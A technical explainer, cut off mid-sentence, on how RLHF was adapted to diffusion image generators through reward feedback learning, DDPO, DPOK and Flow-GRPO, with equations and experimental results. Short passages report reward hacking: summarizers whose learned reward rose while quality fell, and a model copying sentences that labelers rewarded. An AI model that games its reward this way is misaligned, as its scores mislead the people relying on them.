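# Reward feedback learning for image and diffusion models, and how it differs from preference-based RLHF

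## What are RLHF and diffusion models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare the model's outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model then scores new outputs, and further training shifts the original model toward outputs that score well. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and video games, then made it a standard part of building language models, and from 2023 on adapted it to image generators. Most of those generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps.

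One of the adaptations is reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu, Liu and colleagues published in *ImageReward* (2023). It uses the gradient of the reward model's score, which is how fast the score would change with small changes to each pixel, and passes that gradient back into the generator. Other adaptations don't use this gradient. In their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024, updated 2026), Liu, Shao and colleagues put the share of alignment studies about diffusion models at 6.5%, compared with 93.5% for language models.

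### From robots to language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks whose goal people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The researchers showed contractors two clips of the robot's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A reward network learned to predict the answers, while the policy (the model that acts) was trained to maximize the predicted reward. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new behaviors such as the backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. They also kept collecting comparisons during training, which prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses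 in the learned reward.

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text. 5,000 such choices were enough to train the model to match a style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers liked the result, possibly because they could quickly judge a summary's accuracy by looking for copied sentences. The model had learned to produce what these labelers rewarded under their instructions, which differed slightly from what the researchers wanted.

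*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) responded with closer supervision of the labelers and about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Its model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) beat the human-written reference summaries in 61% of judgments. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, beat the references in 43%.

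RLHF took its familiar three-stage form in InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

1. Supervised tuning. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modeling. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and a network with 6 billion parameters learned to score answers in agreement with the rankings.
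3. Policy optimization. The tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model so as to raise the scores.

Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The third stage lowered scores on some public language benchmarks, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into the updates. Ouyang and colleagues also specified that the model had been aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group of labelers and researchers.

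### Turning comparisons into a score

A comparison says only which of two things somebody preferred, and training needs a number. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It takes the chance that a person prefers output A to output B, for the same prompt x, to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

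Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where a gap in Elo points between two players corresponds to a probability that one beats the other.

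Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people really made come out as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other, the loss to minimize is the average over all comparisons of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, if the labeler chose A, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeler chose B, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient nearly three times as large. A ranking of several outputs is split into pairs, so four ranked answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

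The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the data as well as 1.2 and 0.2, and because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the data don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. A reward therefore has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

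The model also allows for disagreement, which is common. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labelers' choices predicted the choices of the others with about 70% accuracy. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

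### The KL penalty

A reward model is an approximation that has seen a limited range of outputs. If the third stage maximized its score and nothing else, the language model could drift into text unlike anything the labelers judged, where the score means little. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the frozen starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer becomes ten times as likely as it was under the frozen model, the penalty lowers its reward by β × log 10, or 0.23 points when β is 0.1. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

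Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model's answers varied and close to the kind the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Experiments, as well as theory, support the need for this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarizers against the same reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted rewards went with worse summaries. This is an early example of reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in what people value.

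Two properties of text shape this procedure. First, a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the KL penalty is easy to compute. Second, tokens are discrete. There is no slightly different version of the word "cat", so a gradient can't run from the score through the token back into the model. PPO avoids this problem because it is a policy-gradient method. It samples answers and uses their scores to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely, without differentiating the reward model. Diffusion models differ from language models in both respects.

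### How a diffusion model learns and generates

The modern recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts with a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 noise levels. With their schedule the image still has a weight of about 0.95 at t = 100, has fallen to 0.28 at t = 500, and is down to 0.006 at t = T, where practically nothing but noise remains. The network receives $x_t$ and t, and its task is to predict the noise:

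$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

Each training example needs one random timestep t and one call to the network. Training uses no human judgments, and the loss is lower when the model's outputs are more like the training images, regardless of the quality of those images.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise at t = T. The network predicts the noise in the current picture, the sampler removes a small part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise, and t drops by one. This is one denoising step, and the sequence of pictures from pure noise to the finished image is a trajectory. Because t counts down from T to 0, late denoising steps have small t.

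Calling the network a thousand times per image is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network can skip most of the steps and leave out the fresh noise, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster. Without fresh noise, the process is deterministic, so the starting noise alone determines the finished image.

Their derivation also brings out a quantity on which reward feedback learning depends. Anyone who knows $x_t$ and has a prediction of the noise in it can solve the mixing formula for the image:

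$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the clean-image estimate, a prediction of the finished image made in one jump from a partly denoised one. Each step of Song and colleagues' sampler computes this estimate and then moves only part of the way toward it. The estimate's quality depends heavily on t, because any error in the predicted noise is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this factor is about 0.3 at t = 100, 3.4 at t = 500 and more than 150 at t = T. They also found that large-scale features appear in the estimates first during sampling, and details last. An early estimate can therefore show where the mountain and the lake will be, but it is a poor basis for judging whether a hand has five fingers.

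A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying its token probabilities, but a diffusion model has no similarly simple formula for the probability of an image. Xu and colleagues cite this as the reason they could not use the language-model procedure unchanged. However, a single step that adds fresh noise has an explicit probability density, which policy-gradient methods for images use.

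### Latents, decoders and text

Running a diffusion model on every pixel takes a lot of computation, and much of it goes into detail that nobody notices. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues therefore first trained two other networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. Compressing by a factor of 8 per side turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid. The diffusion model then learns to generate latents instead of pixels, and the decoder runs once at the end of generation. The formulas are the same whether $x_t$ and $x_0$ stand for pixels or latents.

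A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. At every step, layers of the denoising network combine these vectors with the latent through cross-attention, which determines how much each part of the text influences each part of the picture.

A reward model trained on people's judgments of finished pictures takes a picture as input, so the decoder must turn a latent into a picture before the reward model can score it. Because the decoder is a differentiable network, a gradient can pass from the score through the pixels and the decoder to the latent, and from there into the denoising network, a path that text does not offer.

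### Flow matching

Many newer generators, among them Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use a restatement of the process known as flow matching. *ConceptAttention* (2025) gives the version behind both. Time runs over a continuous range, so that T = 1, and the mixture is a straight line between image and noise:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

Along this line the mixture changes at a constant rate, ε − x₀, its velocity. The network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ learns to predict the velocity where the older network predicted the noise. Generation starts from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted velocity until t reaches 0. The clean-image estimate becomes simpler as well:

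$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Many straight training lines pass near any given noisy picture, each leading to a different image, and the network learns their average direction. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) notes that the generated paths are generally curved for this reason, so one jump from pure noise does not land exactly on the finished image. The paths are still straighter than those of the older formulation, and *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for generative models of random processes, points out that fewer steps therefore suffice. Under either formulation, an early estimate of the clean image is still a rough guess. For convenience, *ConceptAttention* uses the term "diffusion models" in a wide sense that includes flow-matching models.

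Papers use different directions for time, which can make their numbers look contradictory. *StocBench* puts noise at 0 and data at 1. *ImageReward* counts down from T in its algorithm but numbers its 40 denoising steps upward in the text, so "t ≥ 30" in the text refers to the last quarter of the trajectory, where t is small by the convention used here.

### Three routes from preferences to the generator

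ReFL, like language-model RLHF, relies on human preferences. Xu and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 comparisons, and fitted their reward model with the same pairwise loss that OpenAI had used for summaries and for InstructGPT. The methods differ in how the preferences change the generator, so calling only RLHF "preference-based" can be misleading.

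Reward backpropagation methods, such as ReFL, differentiate the reward model with respect to the image and backpropagate that gradient through the generator. Policy-gradient methods use only the value of the reward, making sampled images more or less likely according to their scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

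## What is reward feedback learning, and what did it replace?

Between February and April 2023, four research groups published ways to train image generators on human judgments. Three of them used a reward model to choose or weight a set of images, then trained the generator on those images in the ordinary way. The fourth group, Xu and colleagues, thought this made poor use of the reward model and proposed reward feedback learning (ReFL) instead.

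### Training on images that score well

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) focused on faults that anyone can check at a glance. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open latent diffusion model, often drew the wrong number of objects. The researchers combined objects with counts, colors and backgrounds to make 2,700 prompts, such as two green dogs in a city. They generated about 27,500 images and asked labelers to mark each one good or bad. Labelers accepted 70% of the images for color prompts but only 34% for count prompts.

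A small reward network learned to predict these labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. The researchers also wrote decoy prompts for images that labelers had accepted, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for an image of a red dog, and trained the network to score the true prompt highest. This extra training made the scores more reliable on images and prompts outside the training set.

The generator then trained on this loss, where c is the prompt and x₀ the image:

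$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(c,x_0)\,\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big]$$

In a diffusion model, the noise-prediction loss replaces −log p, so the first term is ordinary training with each image weighted by its reward. An image with a reward of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a reward of 0.1. The second term is ordinary training on 625,000 real images, which keeps the model from overfitting to the narrow range of generated images.

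Raters compared the tuned model with the original on 120 prompts, half of which involved objects the labelers had never judged. Nine people voted on each comparison, and half of the tuned model's samples won at least seven votes for matching the prompt. Image quality fell slightly, and much further in less careful versions of the training. Lee and colleagues suspected that full RLHF, with fresh samples and a KL penalty, might produce better models, but they put it off because reinforcement learning usually takes a lot of tuning.

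Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, were more concerned with looks, particularly the mangled limbs and odd faces that Stable Diffusion tended to produce. They trained a scorer, the Human Preference Score (HPS), on 25,205 choices that users of a Discord server had made among images from a bot. They then used it to filter DiffusionDB, a public collection of images that people had made with Stable Diffusion. For each prompt with n images, they took the image with the highest score and computed

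$$p = \frac{e^{\mathrm{HPS}(\text{best})}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm{HPS}(i)}}$$

The image went into the training set only if p exceeded α/n, where α sets how strict the filter is. Suppose three of four images score 20 and the best scores 21. Then p is about 0.48, and with α = 2 the threshold is 0.5, so the filter rejects the best image. If the best image scores 22, p rises to 0.71 and the image gets in. The filter keeps only images that score clearly higher than the others for the same prompt.

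The same test with the signs reversed found images that were clearly the worst of their group. Those went into the training set too, with the words "Weird image." in front of their prompts, so the model learned to associate bad pictures with that phrase. When the tuned model generates, the phrase serves as a negative prompt. At each denoising step the sampler predicts the noise twice, once for the user's prompt and once for "Weird image.", and combines the two:

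$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{neg}} + s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

When s is greater than 1, this moves the image toward the prompt and away from what the model learned to associate with the word "weird". Wu and colleagues believed that Stable Diffusion could already generate good images and only needed training to distinguish the ones people liked, so a small adjustment to some of its layers would be enough.

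User studies were the only evidence that the adapted model had improved. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which presents a successor to the scorer, says this was partly because nobody had yet studied the biases of the first HPS or of the test prompts. The other reason it gives is that the first HPS had been used to select the adapted model's training data, so a high HPS would have proved little.

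Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, proposed a loop that works for text and images alike. RAFT is short for reward ranked fine-tuning, and each round has three steps:

1. Sample K outputs for each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model on the outputs that survive, then start again.

After enough rounds, the model should produce in one attempt what previously took K attempts. Only the order of the scores matters, so the reward model's scale has no effect. The loop also needs only one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO for language models typically needs four: the model in training, the frozen original, the reward model, and a critic that estimates the expected reward.

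Dong and colleagues considered PPO a poor fit for images because an image's pixels appear together, not in sequence. But a diffusion model does generate in sequence, one denoising step after another, and later reinforcement learning methods rely on this. RAFT's objective also discourages variety, since a model that maximized the reward perfectly would produce only the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. The method's KL penalty is optional.

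In all three methods, the reward model determines which images the generator imitates, or how strongly, before the generator's update begins. The update itself uses the usual noise-prediction loss. Xu and colleagues therefore called such methods indirect, and expected the results to depend heavily on the choice of training images and the improvement to be mild. When a filter selects an image of a knight with a fine face and six fingers, the generator learns to imitate the fingers as well as the face, because a single score for the whole image doesn't show which parts raised it. The gradient of the reward, by contrast, has a separate value for every pixel.

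### Why not copy the language-model procedure?

PPO updates a language model by comparing an answer's probability under the new version of the model with its probability under the version that wrote it. This comparison, like the KL penalty, requires the probability of a complete output, which Xu and colleagues did not have for a latent diffusion model.

The difficulty is that many trajectories can end in the same image. Its probability is a sum over all of them:

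$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 by 512 image holds 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. With 40 denoising steps, the integral runs over about 655,000 variables, too many to compute it directly.

Researchers still accept this premise. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, describe intractable likelihoods as a barrier to applying policy-gradient methods directly. Policy-gradient methods for images eventually got around this barrier by using the probabilities of single denoising steps.

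Xu and colleagues also considered classifier guidance, an older technique that uses a classifier's gradient to steer the sampler while it generates an image. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so the steering has to be repeated for every image. It also needs a classifier trained on partly noisy latents. People can sensibly judge only finished images, so a reward model trained on their judgments has not been trained on such latents.

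### The algorithm

ReFL gets around both problems by differentiating the reward, which requires no likelihood, and by showing the reward model an estimate of the finished picture. Its original settings use T = 40 denoising steps. With t counting down from 40 to 0, one round goes as follows:

1. Take real images with their captions, compute the ordinary noise-prediction loss, and update the generator.
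2. Take a prompt and draw a random stopping point t between 1 and 10.
3. Start from pure noise and run the generator from step 40 down to step t + 1, without storing what a gradient would need. This takes between 30 and 39 calls to the network and produces $x_t$.
4. Call the network once more, on $x_t$, and this time store everything the gradient needs.
5. Use that prediction to jump straight to the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$, which skips any steps that remain.
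6. Decode the estimate into an image z.
7. Score z against the prompt with the reward model.
8. Convert the score into a loss, multiply it by 0.001, send the gradient back to the generator's weights, and update them.

If t comes out as 6, for example, the sampler makes 34 calls without gradients and one with, then jumps over the last five steps. The gradient in the final stage is a product of five factors:

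$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \hat{x}_0}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial \varepsilon_\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial \varepsilon_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

From left to right, the factors measure how the loss changes with the score, the score with each pixel, the pixels with the latent, the latent with the predicted noise, and the predicted noise with the generator's weights. The gradient passes through the reward model and the decoder, but their weights stay fixed.

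The gradient calculation treats the partly denoised latent $x_t$ as a constant, even though the same generator produced it, so the gradient contains no information about how earlier steps could have produced a better $x_t$. This is a considerable simplification, but it saves a lot of memory because the computer stores the intermediate activations of one network call instead of up to 40. The update still affects the earlier steps because every step uses the same weights.

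The real images in the first stage serve partly the same purpose as the KL penalty in language models. Xu and colleagues added them, along with the small weight of 0.001, because the generator otherwise overfitted quickly to the reward. The pretraining loss penalizes the generator only for becoming worse at predicting the noise in real images, whereas the KL penalty measures how far a model has moved from the original.

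### Turning the score into a loss

The paper's formula for converting the score into a loss can't be right as printed. It gives the function as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the loss were ReLU(r), an image with a score of 1.5 would have a loss of 1.5, and training, which minimizes the loss, would push its score down toward 0. An image with a score of −1.5 would have a loss of 0, and the generator would learn nothing from it.

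The released training code uses a different expression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = 0.001 \times \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - r)$$

Now an image that scores −1.5 has a loss of 0.0035 and one that scores 1.5 has a loss of 0.0005, so lowering the loss means raising the score. Each extra point of reward lowers the loss by the same amount, whether the image is terrible or fairly good, until the score reaches 2, after which the loss stops falling. According to the project's documentation by Xu and colleagues, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a random image would exceed 2 about 2% of the time. The ceiling is useful because the loss does not push the generator toward extreme scores, but readers of the paper alone would miss it.

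### Why the gradient enters late

Xu and colleagues chose the last ten steps after tracking the scores of unfinished images. They used one prompt, for a photograph of mountains and a small lake, to generate images from several random seeds, and scored the clean-image estimate at each of the 40 steps. All the scores were low during the first 15 steps. Between steps 15 and 30, some good images began to stand out, but the final order was still unclear. After about 30 steps, the scores generally separated the images that would turn out well from those that wouldn't.

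This pattern is unsurprising because errors in the predicted noise distort the early clean-image estimates most. Under the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the factor that multiplies those errors falls to about 1 by the start of the last quarter of denoising. A reward model trained only on finished images gives the earlier, blurry estimates low scores.

Xu and colleagues found that taking the gradient at the last step made training very unstable and gave bad results, even though the estimate is most accurate there, so they drew the step at random from ten. They did not explain why the last step worked badly. Later work revisited which steps carry the gradient and how many.

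### The original experiment

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with the three indirect methods by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each, using their own reward model, ImageReward, throughout. Each method used the same learning rate and made one pass over its own data. ReFL's batches held 64 real images and 64 prompts. People ranked the models' images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 prompts designed to be difficult. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each tuned model won against the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, so 50% means no improvement.

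| Method | Real users' prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, round 1 | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, round 2 | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, round 3 | 21.0% | 26.2% |

ReFL came first on both sets and was the only method with a clear gain on the difficult prompts. However, its images beat those from filtering in only 52% of direct comparisons. If each of the 466 prompts contributed one comparison, the standard error would be about 2.3 percentage points, and 52% would be hard to tell from a tie. ReFL's 58.8% win rate against the original model would still be a clear lead.

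Reward weighting and RAFT made the model worse, although both had succeeded in their inventors' own experiments. Xu and colleagues attributed this partly to the prompts, because Lee and colleagues had built their method around simple combinations of objects, colors and numbers, whereas real users write long, complicated requests. Xu and colleagues also pointed out that weights between 0 and 1 can reduce a bad image's influence but not reverse it, so the generator keeps learning from bad images.

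The way Xu and colleagues re-created reward weighting probably made that problem worse. Lee and colleagues had trained their reward on labels of 0 and 1, so a clearly bad image would get a weight near 0. ImageReward's scores center on zero and can be negative. To fit them into the required range, Xu and colleagues gave the lowest score in the sample a weight of 0 and the highest a weight of 1, and scaled the others linearly in between. If the scores ran from −3 to 3, a mediocre image with a score of 0 would get a weight of 0.5, and a good image with a score of 1 would count only twice as much as a bad one with a score of −1. This version's failure is therefore weaker evidence against the version that Lee and colleagues tested.

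RAFT's decline has a similar complication. In each round, the model generated ten images for each of 10,000 prompts and trained on the best image for each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute the falling win rate to overfitting and to training on images that were poor even when they were the best of ten. They list no real images in RAFT's training set, while the other three methods all had some. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can drift for reasons unrelated to the reward, and real images might have slowed the decline.

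It is also unclear how much of ReFL's success came from the reward gradient. ReFL uses the gradient, but it also generates new images from the current model throughout training, while filtering and reward weighting work from a fixed collection. RAFT generates new images too, but only between rounds. A fair test of the gradient alone would hold the supply of images constant. The comparison also includes no policy-gradient method and no DPO, so it can't show how ReFL compares with reinforcement learning.

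In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues measured how much ReFL had transferred from the reward model to the generator. They generated 64 images per prompt with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used ImageReward to select the best. On real users' prompts, these selected images beat the original model's ordinary output 73.3% of the time, compared with 58.4% for single images from the ReFL model. The average ImageReward score was 0.11 for the original model, 0.61 after ReFL and 1.34 for the best of 64. ReFL therefore achieved about two fifths of the score gain from best-of-64 selection while generating only one image per request.

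The same experiment also tested ReFL with two other reward models. The win rate was 56.9% with PickScore, a scorer trained on the choices of web app users, and 52.9% with HPS. Changing the reward model affected the result about as much as switching from filtering to ReFL. Xu and colleagues described ReFL as an approximation of RLHF and called for unbiased methods with a firmer theoretical basis.

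## How does reinforcement learning train an image generator from scores alone?

In May 2023, a month after ReFL, two groups published denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) and DPOK, which are policy-gradient methods for diffusion models. Both need only a number for each finished image. They avoid having to compute the probability of a complete image, the obstacle Xu and colleagues had met. Instead, they use only the trajectories they sample, whose probabilities are easy to compute one step at a time.

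### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, described denoising as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions. Its parts correspond to image generation as follows:

- The state is the prompt c, the step number t and the current noisy latent $x_t$.
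- The action is the next, slightly less noisy latent $x_{t-1}$.
- The policy is the probability $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ with which the generator produces that latent.
- The reward is $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step and zero after all the others.

The policy has a simple form. At each step the network's prediction determines a mean $\mu_\theta$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The log-probability of the step is therefore

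$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of these terms, plus one for the starting noise that doesn't depend on the network. Because the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0,c)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

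This is the score-function gradient, also known as REINFORCE. In statistics, "score" means the gradient of a log-probability, not the reward. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so the method doesn't require differentiating it.

Suppose one number in the latent had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampler drew 0.58. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is 0.08/0.01 = 8. A positive reward moves the mean up toward 0.58, and a negative reward moves it down. One trajectory gives little evidence about whether 0.58 was a good choice, because the draw was random and thousands of other numbers changed at the same time. Over many trajectories, the changes that tend to accompany high rewards add up, while the rest mostly cancel.

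If all rewards were positive, every sampled step would become more likely, just by different amounts. Black and colleagues therefore subtracted a running average of the rewards for the same prompt and divided by their standard deviation. The resulting advantage, A, is negative for a below-average image, so training can move the generator away from bad images, which reward weighting can't do.

### Reusing samples and limiting the change

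The score-function gradient is valid only for images from the current generator, so each batch permits one update. Sampling is expensive, however, since each of Black and colleagues' images took 50 denoising steps. A second version of DDPO makes four updates from each batch of 256 images. After the first update, the trajectories come from a slightly outdated generator, and an importance ratio corrects for this:

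$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

In the example, moving the mean from 0.50 to 0.51 makes a draw of 0.58 about 8% more likely, so the ratio is 1.08. The correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ too much. DDPO therefore clips the ratio, as PPO does, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

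This objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1 + ε for an above-average image or falls below 1 − ε for a below-average one, so changing the step's probability further in that direction brings no benefit. Black and colleagues needed an ε of 0.0001, which is very small for reinforcement learning.

Clipping limits each round of updates, but many small changes can still take the model a long way from the original. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two distributions of finished images again requires the probabilities that nobody can compute. But Fan and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, so they penalized that sum. When both models use the same $\sigma_t$, the divergence at one step is

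$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

The penalty thus compares the predictions of the trained and original networks on the latents that the trained model is producing now.

### What DDPO and DPOK achieved

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four rewards. The first favored images with small JPEG file sizes, and the second favored large ones. The third was an aesthetics predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. The fourth used LLaVA, a vision-language model (VLM, a language model that also takes images as input). LLaVA described the image, and a text-similarity measure compared the description with the prompt.

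On the file-size and aesthetics tasks, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted training for the same number of scored images. The comparison also addresses a doubt about ReFL's original experiment, where the winning method used more recently generated images than its rivals. Black and colleagues let the reward-weighted method collect new images over several rounds and varied how often it did so. Collecting more often helped up to a point, but the method never matched DDPO.

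The VLM experiment used prompts such as a dolphin riding a bike. The original model had never drawn that scene successfully, so training on that prompt alone would have given no useful signal, but the model got better at it after training on many such prompts together. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, which the researchers had not asked for. They suggested that pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

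Fan and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator. They first trained on one prompt at a time, such as "Four wolves in the park", using 20,000 images each for reinforcement learning and reward-weighted training. Eight raters preferred the reinforcement-learning images for both quality and agreement with the prompt. Training on larger sets of prompts raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 MS-COCO captions and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 prompts from the DrawBench benchmark. Aesthetic scores barely changed. These averages were measured on the training prompts with the training reward, so they show that the optimization worked, but not that people would like the images.

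In a smaller test with the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, it drew flowers, and the average reward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

### Making a flow sampler random

Flow-matching generators normally use deterministic samplers, which causes two problems for policy gradients. First, each latent has only one possible next value, so $\sigma_t = 0$ and the Gaussian formula breaks down. Second, the starting noise is the only source of variety, so the sampler never produces different continuations from the same latent.

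Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, changed the sampler and left the network's structure alone. In mathematical terms, they replaced an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which describes a path without randomness, with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which includes it. One step of size Δt becomes

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - v_\theta\,\Delta t - \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\varepsilon\,\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$$

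The first two terms are the deterministic step. The third removes a little more of the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$, and the fourth adds new random noise ε to replace it.

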